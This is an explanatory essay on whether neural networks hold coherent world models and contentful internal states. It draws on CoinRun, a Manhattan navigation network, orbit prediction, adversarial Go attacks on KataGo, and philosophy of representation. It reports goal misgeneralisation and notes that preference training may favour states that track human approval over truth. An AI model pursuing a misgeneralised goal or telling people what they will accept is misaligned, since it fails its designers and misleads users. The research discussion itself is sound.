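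The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, unlike the reward for the cleaning robot that hid its mess.

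Training couldn't correct the mistake because "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. A weight changes according to the input, the action taken and the reward. If the designers had instead given 10 points for reaching the last spot in the level, with or without a coin, the agent would have received the same reward at the same moment in every training run. With the same random choices, every update would have been identical, and so would the final weights. The agent's behaviour with a moved coin therefore depended on which rule was easier for the network to learn, and going right is easier than recognising a coin.

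Success rates can hide this shortfall. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent used to measure how often agents collect the coin merely in passing.

The claim that the agent wanted to reach the end was also wrong. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it carried on through. Yet the agent's value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy had learned to keep going right, while the value function had learned to predict reward at a wall, so an observer describing what "the agent" wanted would have had to choose between the two.

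They also used a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018 for deciding when it is justified to say that a system has a goal. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a fixed rule without one. In a small grid maze, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 0.07. So in a sense the CoinRun agent had a goal, but not the one observers assumed. However, the method considers only behaviour, so it would give the same result whether the agent planned its route or reacted from moment to moment.

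### How much variety it takes

Moving the coin in training gives the two goals different rewards. Langosco's agents went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere in the level.

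These results suggest that a little variety is enough, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed that it may not be. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Pursuing the wrong goal costs nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

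$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{wrong goal}} \le \alpha$$

where $V$ is the average score. If one level in a thousand distinguishes the goals, an agent with the wrong goal falls at most 0.001 short of the best possible average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can stop there. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. They also tested methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and 1 per cent was enough for all of them in this maze. But these methods depend on a good estimate of that score. In a game with keys and chests, where it is hard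 to estimate, one of them did worse than ordinary training.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had a skill but the wrong goal, a network can pursue the right goal with information that doesn't fit together. The main example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which also reports the Othello comparison between random and championship games, is a network that learned to give directions in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network received each route as a list of tokens giving the start, the destination, and then directions such as "north" and "east". It learned by prediction and never saw the map.

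The network trained on shortest routes nearly always produced a valid route between pairs of places it hadn't seen together in training, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activity 91 per cent of the time. The network had learned the city's layout by the standards many researchers used for Othello-GPT.

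The study questions those standards with a deliberately exaggerated example. Two players drop discs into a frame with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Accuracy on the next step can therefore be nearly perfect without any information about the current state.

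A stricter test compares different routes to the same intersection. On a real map, what you can do next depends only on where you are. Suppose one route goes north and then west, and another goes west and then north. If both are headed for the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after each. If it allows "north, north, east" after only one of them, no single map fits its answers. The network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only 10 per cent of the time. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that it was as if turning right gave him one map of Manhattan and turning left gave him another.

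The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted a network's directions. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have had to pass above neighbouring streets. To check whether a few mistakes in the directions could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

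Then they introduced detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones.

| Share of turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% valid | 99% valid |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The fall to 69 per cent is worse than it looks. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of routes that long would have no detour. The network's score is therefore roughly what we would expect if a single detour nearly always ruined the route.

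The impossible map printed in the study came from the network trained on random routes (right-hand column), which handled detours very well. That network almost always distinguished different places, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. The networks trained on shortest routes also had incoherent maps, so the map alone can't explain which networks would fail. As with Othello, the network learned more about its world from varied, aimless sequences than from sensible ones.

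Some of the incoherence also depends on the design of the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantially better results on the same streets from networks with 48 layers instead of 12. It also tests only routes that require planning no further ahead than the training routes did, because a network with a sound map may still make inconsistent predictions when it fails to plan far enough ahead.

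### Planets without gravity

People often use what they know for a purpose they never practised. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could do this with planetary orbits. They trained it to predict the positions of planets in ten million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, even in systems it hadn't seen.

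They then gave the network some further training to output the force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance by Newton's law. A network that predicted orbits by way of gravity should have found this easy. Its forces were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The true law and one of the five are

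$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The second formula doesn't include distance at all. A search for formulas can produce nonsense from any noisy data, but the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions.

Three commercial language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly in a small version of the test. They received the positions and ten sample values but were not told that the values were forces. They could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so their mistake was not noticing that it applied.

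Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the original failure to how the network received its coordinates. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were unrelated, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly and represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds, which are too imprecise for any network to work out a law about distance.

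In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. When the network could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly and the force less well. The reverse was true when the network could use only the last two positions. The networks with the longer history also predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over the force.

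Their evidence comes from probes, without interventions, so it doesn't establish that the networks used the forces to make their predictions. But it does change how we should interpret the earlier failure. Kepler's ellipses are a general and correct description of a planet's path around a single sun, and they contain no forces, so a network that had learned them would fail a test for Newton's law without having relied on shortcuts. The evidence against Vafa's network is that it gave five different laws for five samples, which neither Kepler's ellipses nor Newton's law would explain.

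Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves in Othello and trained them further to write out the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one. The networks had recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves. What they had learned also helped with another task. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, a network that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

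### Superhuman Go programs and a ring of stones

Apart from the three commercial models, these networks were fairly small, but a system that is better than any person at its task can also have faults. KataGo is a Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned mainly from games against itself and also searches ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it.

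In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays on as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacking program itself loses to human amateurs.

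KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after some further training, the attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but a different attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The new rings were larger or had different shapes inside them. These differences hardly matter to correct play, and people find all the positions easy to handle.

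The attacks won less often against the defended program than against the undefended one. But a player who understands why one ring can die has no trouble with a larger one, while KataGo had to learn about the new rings separately. The fault isn't specific to one kind of network, because Go programs that use a different design, the vision transformer, were also vulnerable.

KataGo couldn't beat professionals without tracking a great deal about which stones are alive and which are dead, so its ordinary play isn't a fluke. Its method evidently works for the shapes that come up when two strong players try to win, but fails for a shape that neither would normally build.

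### People have patchy models too

It would be unfair to require a network to be more coherent than people are. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues had volunteers learn their way around a virtual maze that couldn't exist in reality. Hidden "wormholes" moved the volunteers elsewhere or turned them round as they walked, and they didn't notice. Like the Manhattan network, they learned to get around, but when asked to take shortcuts, they set off in directions that no flat map could fit.

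People's understanding of physics is also uneven. Mary Kaiser and colleagues (1986) found that some people wrongly expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube, but correctly expect water from a curved hose to go straight. In a small way, they too apply different laws to different cases. On goals, Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love.

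This reply refutes the argument that a network with any incoherence in its model has no model at all. By that standard, the volunteers in the maze had learned nothing, yet they found their way. The reply is weaker evidence that people and these networks fail in the same way. Two equal lines can still look unequal after you measure them, but you can use the measurement to cut a shelf to the right length. A driver who meets a closed street may take a poor detour but seldom loses track of the city, whereas one wrong turn usually ruined the shortest-route network's directions. People could also deal with the rings of stones, which a network could not.

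The comparison also depends on which network we choose, since the one trained on random routes handled awkward detours. How far a given system's structure extends therefore has to be tested case by case.

### Telling a general structure from a collection of shortcuts

Both explanations predict good performance under familiar conditions, so researchers have to find a case where the predictions differ. For the Key Minigrid agent, the question might be whether its network represents that keys open doors or has only a habit that happens to take the agent past the key. Four kinds of test would provide evidence.

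| Test | What researchers would do | If the network represents what keys do | If it has only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Start the agent at the locked door without the key | It goes to look for the key | It pushes at the door or wanders |
| New goals | Reward it for a different task that needs the key | It learns the task in few attempts | It learns hardly faster than an untrained agent |
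| Consistency | Bring it to the same situation by two different routes | It acts the same way both times | Its action depends on the route |
| Intervention | Change the activity that a probe reads as "has the key" | It acts as if it had lost or gained the key | It carries on as before |

Each of these can mislead researchers who use it alone. An agent that has the information may still fail under changed conditions because it can't plan far enough or because the new scene is too unlike those in its training. Passing covers only the changes somebody thought to test. Tests with new goals require further training, which alters the network under study. The orbit experiments also show how much the result can depend on the form of the network's numerical inputs.

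Researchers can check consistency without looking inside the network, and doing so exposes faults that they would miss by checking only whether its answers are good. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in the tests from 2024. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed. An agent without memory passes the test trivially, because it receives the same input whichever route it took. The test can also be too strict, as it was for the network that failed it half the time but still handled detours.

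Interventions can show what the network uses, as they did for the Sokoban agent's plans, but only in the situations where researchers try them.

The tests work best when they target a particular rival explanation. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing it, but not whether the agent was running to the wall or just running right. Making the wall passable allowed researchers to distinguish between those two explanations.

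However, researchers can only test a rival explanation they have thought of, and no one had thought of rings of stones despite KataGo's enormous number of games. Wang and colleagues found that weakness by rewarding a program for beating KataGo. Such a search doesn't need a theory of what the network has learned, only a way to score its failures. A search that finds no failures is better evidence of a general structure than any number of successes in ordinary games, though how much better depends on how thorough the search was.

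## What would make an internal state be about something

Even if a network passes all of these tests, whether its internal states are about anything remains an open philosophical question. In the Sokoban agent, a certain pattern of activity at a square, L, predicts that the agent will push a box off that square to the left, and researchers changed where the agent pushed boxes by adding patterns of this kind. The researchers who trained the probe gave L its label, "this box will be pushed left". If L also has content of its own, it can be right or wrong about the box even if nobody labels it. The main accounts of content disagree about whether L has such content.

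### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He had in mind programs that store symbols such as KEY and DOOR and rearrange them by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He compared them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. People who read Chinese can use the dictionary because they already connect some of the words with things. The program has no such connections, so in Harnad's view its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

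Harnad proposed a solution in which a system learns to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input, perhaps with a neural network, and attaches symbols to those categories. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it met. Harnad was asking how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, whether or not the system understands anything. This is narrower than the question behind John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) stress the difference in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

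### Why correlation is too cheap

Harnad's remedy connects symbols to detectors, but a detector's connection with the world may be only a correlation. A thermometer's reading, for example, correlates with the temperature of the air around its bulb. If it hangs above a radiator, it may show 30°C in a room at 18°C. We call that reading wrong because we want the room's temperature, but it is right about the air around the bulb. If a state is about whatever it correlates with, we can explain away every apparent mistake in this way, and a state that can't be mistaken has no content.

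L has the same problem. Suppose the agent goes on to push the box left nine times in ten, and otherwise changes its plan and pushes the box up. L might be about left pushes and wrong one time in ten, or it might be about "a push left, or up after a change of plan" and never wrong. The frequencies are the same either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second reading.

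A single state also correlates with too many things for correlation alone to settle what it is about. Suppose the agent pushes a box left off 2 per cent of all squares, but off 90 per cent of the squares where L is active. By the measure used for signalling games, L then carries log₂(0.9/0.02), or about 5.5 bits, of information about the push. It also carries information about nearby walls, the position of a target and the activity at the next square. Choosing the one L carries the most information about wouldn't help, because that could easily be one of L's immediate causes inside the network.

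In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an account of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be in error, identify which states have content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states.

### Content from a history of reward

Teleosemantics starts from the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. A heart fails if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. An internal state could likewise have the function of indicating something, and it would be mistaken if it occurred when that thing was absent. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea developed well-known versions of this account.

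Dretske's version, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), suits trained networks because it relies on learning. Suppose an animal has a state that tends to occur when food is near. Reward strengthens the state's influence on the animal's movements because the state indicates food. The state then has the function of indicating food. The learning rule that trained the small vehicle can work in a similar way. When L was active and the box could go left towards a target, moves that L influenced helped to solve the puzzle, so training strengthened that influence. If boxes in those places had usually been stuck against a wall, the same rule would have weakened it. On Dretske's account, L would influence the agent's moves because of what it indicated, and it would have a function that it could fail to fulfil.

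Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that networks trained on correct answers, like those trained only on reward, meet Dretske's conditions. In his view, reward training adds sensitivity to how outputs change later inputs, as when one push makes room for the next.

This account doesn't give a function to everything that a probe can read. Probes also pick up patterns that merely accompany a state like L, and such a pattern would have gone through the same training without contributing to the agent's success. A teleosemanticist therefore needs interventions to establish which state contributes to success, and evidence about training to establish why that state lasted. In the Sokoban agent's training, readable plans appeared together with the benefit of extra time before moving. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns plans in general rather than L in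 particular.

### The frog and the fly

People can usually describe a history of success in more than one way. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain cells in the frog's eye respond to small dark dots moving against a still background. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) recall in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that these "fly detectors" dominated philosophical discussion of representation for years. Around a pond, such dots are mostly flies, so frogs that snapped at dots ate flies and survived. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the cells' activity is about flies, but if it is about small dark moving things, the frog was right about the pellet and just unlucky. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which description is correct when both fit every meal.

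CoinRun is an even clearer case, because rewarding the agent for reaching the coin would have produced the same weights as rewarding it for reaching the end of the level. A teleosemanticist could say that the agent's states are about the coin, since reaching the coin triggered the reward. But this implies that two agents with the same weights and behaviour could have states that are about different things.

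The candidates for what L is about include "box", "movable thing" and "reward ahead", because every movable object in the agent's training was a box and moving boxes well earned reward. Millikan would look at the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer, and ask what has to be true for it to succeed in the way it succeeded before. The frog's tongue feeds the frog only if it catches food, so on her view the frog's state is about food. Karen Neander would look at the part that produces the state and ask which features it has the function of responding to. In the frog, those features are small size, dark colour and movement.

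Their approaches can also give different results for L. Suppose a designer added a barrel that slid like a box but had its own input code, and L came on for the barrel. Millikan's approach favours counting L as accurate, because the later steps need only something that can move left along a useful route. Neander's favours counting it as a mistake, because the network learned to produce L in response to the code for a box.

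"Reward ahead" is easier to exclude. Reward explains why every reinforced state lasted, so it would give all of them the same content. To explain what L in particular contributed, we have to mention something on that square moving in that direction. The agent's value function is an exception because its role is to estimate reward.

The remaining ambiguity between "box" and "movable thing" matters little, because L is mistaken on either reading if a wall blocks the way. There is also no reason to expect a network's states to match English words exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such states may be partly or fully "alien", because a network may track what matters for prediction or reward without using the categories people use.

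It is less clear whether L is a prediction or a command. A probe can forecast the push from L, but adding L also makes the push more likely, as a command would. Millikan proposed in 1995 that simple signals often both describe a situation and direct a response to it. If L does both, it is false when the box can't go left, but only unfulfilled when the agent changes its plan. This also solves the disjunction problem in the earlier example, because the pushes up were changes of plan, so L's description needn't include them.

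### Whether the past matters

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical double of him. The double would walk and talk as he did, but it would have no history of evolution or learning, so on a strictly historical account its states would be about nothing. Similarly, an untrained network's random weights could, by extreme luck, match those of the trained Sokoban agent. The two networks would play identically and respond identically to every intervention, yet on that account L would have content only in the trained network. Ordinary copies are less of a problem, because people copy a network's weights when the original works, so Millikan can treat the copy as a descendant that inherits the original's functions.

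Critics doubt that content could depend on a past that leaves no trace in the system. Defenders can reply that other properties do, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, sides with the critics and holds that a part's function depends on what it now contributes to the mechanism. Shea's account allows a compromise, because functions can come from evolution, from learning or from a contribution to the system's own persistence. The lucky network could then begin to acquire content once the results of its behaviour affected whether that behaviour continued.

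The real Sokoban agent has both a training history and a present use for L, so the dispute doesn't change the conclusion about it. But if history matters, experiments on a finished network can't establish on their own what its states are about. Researchers also need records of its training, because probing the network can't show how its weights came about.

### Content from a usable match

Gładziejewski proposes that an internal representation works like a map. He uses the philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a driverless car on an S-shaped track. The car contains a groove with the same S shape. As the car moves, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove matches the track, and it would crash if the groove had a different shape. Gładziejewski takes the groove to be about the track on which it would have guided the car successfully,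 so it can misrepresent the track the car is actually on.

Gładziejewski gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something, without claiming that each is necessary. He requires more than a match that guides action, because by that standard a door key would represent its lock.

- Structural resemblance: relations among the parts of the state match relations among the parts of the thing. In agents of the Sokoban design, activity spreads between neighbouring squares along the routes that boxes can take.
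- Action guidance: another part of the system uses the state to act, and its success depends on the match. Changing L and similar patterns changed the box's route.
- Decouplability: the state can do its job without direct contact with the thing. L is active before the push happens, so the push can't be causing it. But the agent sees the board at every step, and the experiments don't show whether it could plan with the board out of sight.
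- Error detection: the system can register that the state is wrong, either because an action fails or because a prediction doesn't come true. The agent drops routes that run into walls, but it does so before acting. A better test would be to fix a box to the floor, let the agent push in vain, and see whether L switches off.

L clearly meets the first two conditions, meets the third for future pushes, and only partly meets the fourth. So it is much more like a map than the frog's detector is, though it falls short of Gładziejewski's guarantee.

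The mathematician Max Newman explained in 1928 why resemblance can't do the work alone. His target was Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Let $V$ be a relation between internal states, $H$ a relation between things, and $f$ a rule that pairs each state with a thing. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, defines a structural correspondence by

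$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

for all the states. Now take any things at all, provided there are as many of them as there are states, and pair them off however you like. Define $H$ as the relation that holds between two things exactly when $V$ holds between their partners. The formula is then true by definition. Four active squares on a planned route, each passing its activity to the next, match four squares of the board. They match the four movements of a symphony just as well.

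Defenders of the account reply that the system has to use the match. The agent solves the puzzle because its route fits the board, and the symphony doesn't help explain that. Artiga's test for use is to weaken the match between the two relations and see whether the system does worse. Some crickets have cells that fire faster when a bat's ultrasound arrives. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off. Raising the ratio to 100 would not change how well the cricket escapes, so the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them.

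The Sokoban design passes this test, because the choice between rival routes broke down when researchers removed some of the weights between channels. But where the computer stores each square's numbers doesn't matter, because a programmer could shuffle the squares together with their connections and the agent would play as before. Artiga makes a similar point about the brain's visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in view. If that layout only saves wiring, the brain isn't using it as a map.

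But the test is easy to pass. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar passes it, because the association helps the bee only if colour and nectar really are connected. Artiga doubts that any definition of structural representation picks out the special class of states its supporters are looking for.

Butlin questions whether structure makes something a model. In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021), he draws on reinforcement learning, where researchers call an agent model-based because of what its information is about, not how it stores it. For example, two tables for Key Minigrid could have the same format, with one giving the situation that follows each action in each situation and the other giving the total reward to expect. Only the first would be a model of the game. If Butlin is right, finding a map-like layout inside a network isn't the same as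 finding a world model. His argument also presupposes some other account of content, since we can't sort tables by what their entries are about until we know what makes the entries about anything.

### Content from use

Inferential-role accounts explain a state's meaning by its role in inference with other states. Someone who infers "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" and "B" separately, is using "and" correctly, and on these accounts meaning "and" requires nothing more. The codes in the signalling games got their meaning in much this way, from the states that led to each signal and the acts that followed it.

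Researchers can describe the role of a state like L. A box with a free path to its left helps to activate L, which helps to activate the same pattern at the next square, competes with patterns for other directions, and leads to a push. A person's belief that a box will go left has similar links and many more. For example, the person can mention the push to a friend or regret it afterwards. L would therefore have only a small part of the content that the English words have.

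Links inside the network can't determine whether L is about left or right. If the whole game were mirrored, including the moves, every internal link could stay the same, as with the mirror-image squares in Othello. Gilbert Harman addressed this problem by counting a state's links to its surroundings as part of its role. On this view, L is about left because the outputs it favours send boxes left, just as the wires determined which way the vehicle turned.

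In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection. If every link contributes to a state's content, one more training update changes the content of every state, and two agents with different weights never have states with the same content. A defender can reply that only the important links count. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main elements in five trained agents, which suggests that the choice of links needn't be arbitrary, but the defender still needs a principle for deciding which ones are important.

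### Content as a way of predicting behaviour

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is any deeper fact about content for such accounts to describe. We can predict a chess program's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose sensible moves. He called the last approach the intentional stance. In his view, if this approach predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense in which anything does. The method devised by Laurent Orseau and colleagues addresses a similar question quantitatively, by comparing how well a goal-seeking agent and a fixed rule account for a system's behaviour.

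On this view, content belongs to the whole agent. If assuming that the agent intends to push this box left lets us predict its next ten moves, then it has that intention, and L helps explain how the agent carries it out. An agent that played the same way without any pattern like L would have the same intention.

Dennett used a thermostat to explain how such states come to be about one thing instead of another. In *True Believers* (1981), he pointed out that the same device, connected differently, could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it is about heat in particular. The more a system can sense and do, the fewer environments it would work in. The vehicle would work as well with lamps as with food, but the Sokoban agent's many connections would suit very few other games.

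The intentional stance can mislead. An observer could predict most routes of an agent of this design by assuming that it prefers short ones, although the channels that hold its plan don't encode length. Dennett can reply that this assumption captures a real but imperfect pattern, as descriptions of people do. A vast look-up table that produced the same moves is a harder case for him. An observer taking the stance would attribute the same beliefs to the table, although nothing in it would correspond to the mechanism that the interventions revealed.

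### Skilled action without content

Radical enactivists deny that skilled action needs content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin give the example of chasing and grasping a leaf as it swirls in the wind. The movements are directed at the leaf, but in their view nothing in the person represents it. They accept that inner states correlate with the world, but argue that this doesn't make those states true or false, as in the case of the thermometer. On this view, L would be part of what lets the agent handle boxes skilfully, but it couldn't be right or wrong about anything.

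Rusanen and colleagues reply to enactivists using reinforcement learning. A person who reaches for the leaf has to combine vision with touch and the sense of where the limbs are, and to choose among many possible movements. Because conditions keep changing, repeating actions that worked before won't always be enough. The planning systems they describe use a value function and a forward model, which predicts the next situation for each possible action. They argue that enactivists, in criticizing representations, wrongly treat them all as kinds of fly detector, states that a stimulus triggers and that record what is there. The result of an action can't trigger a forecast of that result, because it doesn't exist yet.

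The reply fits L well in one respect, because L concerns a push that may be many moves away. An enactivist who appeals to the reactivation of past experience has to explain how the agent arranges reactivated patterns into a workable route on a board it has never seen. The fit is loose in another respect, because Rusanen and colleagues discuss planners with a forward model, and nobody gave the Sokoban agent one. The agent counts as such a planner only because training produced weights that encode some of the effects of pushes.

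They also make a large concession by saying that forward models represent the algorithm's own simplified environment, not real hands and leaves. This doesn't matter in Sokoban, where boxes exist only in the game, but it matters for a robot. They also hold that reward, not accuracy, is the measure of success for these states, so Hutto and Myin could ask why the states count as representations. A better answer is that value estimates can be wrong. An agent that expects a total reward of 0.8 and on average receives 0.3 has made an error, and temporal-difference learning corrects errors of this kind. Value estimates therefore have a standard of accuracy that a bare correlation lacks.

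### Vectors instead of symbols

A language model uses vectors, or lists of numbers, such as its embeddings, instead of the symbols in Harnad's programs. These vectors reflect how people use words, so they are less arbitrary than KEY and DOOR, but whether they are about anything beyond text is an open question. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish several things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and links among words, and treat the link between a representation and what it represents as central.

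Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution is a form of teleosemantics with two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system. They argue in their post that text can meet the first condition because the people who produce it live in the world and write about it. Most people know about quarks only through a similar chain of books and diagrams. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is less of a problem for lasting facts, since texts call Canberra the capital of Australia mostly because it is the capital.

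For the second condition, they rely mainly on the further training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate. When that training favours accurate answers, whether an answer succeeds depends on facts about the world. A state that carries the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps the model give the favoured answer, and the state persists for that reason. They claim only that such states have content, not that the model understands anything.

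The frog's problem also applies to preference training. If the people who compare answers look up the capital of Australia, the facts affect the reward, but if they rely on memory, the reward depends on what they believe. A state that tracks the truth and one that tracks what people will accept lead to the same reward as long as those beliefs are correct, but training favours the second when they are wrong. The argument is therefore most convincing where somebody checks the facts or a program tests the answer. Elsewhere, training may have selected states for information about human approval. Approval is also something outside the text, so preference training could still give a state the function of tracking something in the world, though perhaps that would be approval rather than a fact about Australia.

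There is also little direct evidence that training kept any particular state because of the information it carried. Reward training often strengthens abilities a model already had. Under teleosemantics, a state can acquire a function by being kept as well as by being created, but someone would have to show why it was kept.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough to make an internal state about something. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may keep a record of the board because the record improves its predictions, as Othello-GPT appears to. This is most plausible in domains that, unlike ordinary prose, have strict rules and a single hidden state that determines what can come next.

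Iwan Williams applies the structural account to language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found activity in such models that follows the order of historical events, with later events further along a particular direction. The match might be a coincidence, or it might exist because both the activity and the events match a third structure, the patterns in how people write about dates, and the model might be using only those patterns. To show that the order of events itself matters, researchers would have to show that the model succeeds at some task because its activity matches that order. Williams considers this a real possibility, but hard to establish for a system whose inputs and outputs are all text.

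Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera or a body doesn't automatically help make a model's internal states about something. A model that receives images may learn only patterns among pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. The two researchers see more promise in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links what the system perceives and does to whether it succeeds.

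Commenters on the 2026 post returned to Harnad's starting point. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. His objection doesn't address the condition about selection, and it concerns understanding, which the post expressly sets aside. Wojciech Kryszak's comment is harder to answer. Engineers also tune an ordinary feedback controller, such as a car's cruise control, until its internal states guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success of both the controller and the language model. A teleosemanticist can accept that the controller has a state about the car's speed, but this makes content very common. The alternative is to add requirements like Gładziejewski's, which many states in language models might fail.

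Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the teleosemantic solution. He describes grounding as something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. Like the enactivists, he finds it in basic minds without representational content, and he holds that language coordinates with this contact but doesn't create it. On that view, preference training could not ground a language model, because a lower reward changes the model's weights without mattering to it. But this requirement differs from Harnad's. An organism's concerns may explain why an error matters to it, while teleosemanticists are trying to explain what makes a state an error. Cojocariu's view challenges their explanation only if something must matter to someone to be an error.

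The table applies each account to L and to a state that helps a preference-trained language model answer "Canberra".

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on L | Verdict on the "Canberra" state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Evolution or training selected the state for the information it carries | Probably about a box, or movable thing, that can go left | About the capital if checked facts shaped the reward, otherwise perhaps about approval |
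| Structural representation | The system uses a match between relations inside it and relations in the world | Largely qualifies, with error detection untested | Open, because the model may be using the structure of text |
| Inferential role | The state has the right links to other states and, for Harman, to the surroundings | A thin content, with "left" fixed by the effects of the moves | Rich links to other words, but only indirect links to the city |
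| Intentional stance | Treating the system as having beliefs and desires predicts what it does | The agent means to push the box left, and L helps to explain how | The model believes that Canberra is the capital, as far as this predicts its answers |
| Radical enactivism | Content needs more than correlation and skilled control | No content | No content from correlation alone |

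## Whether such states amount to understanding

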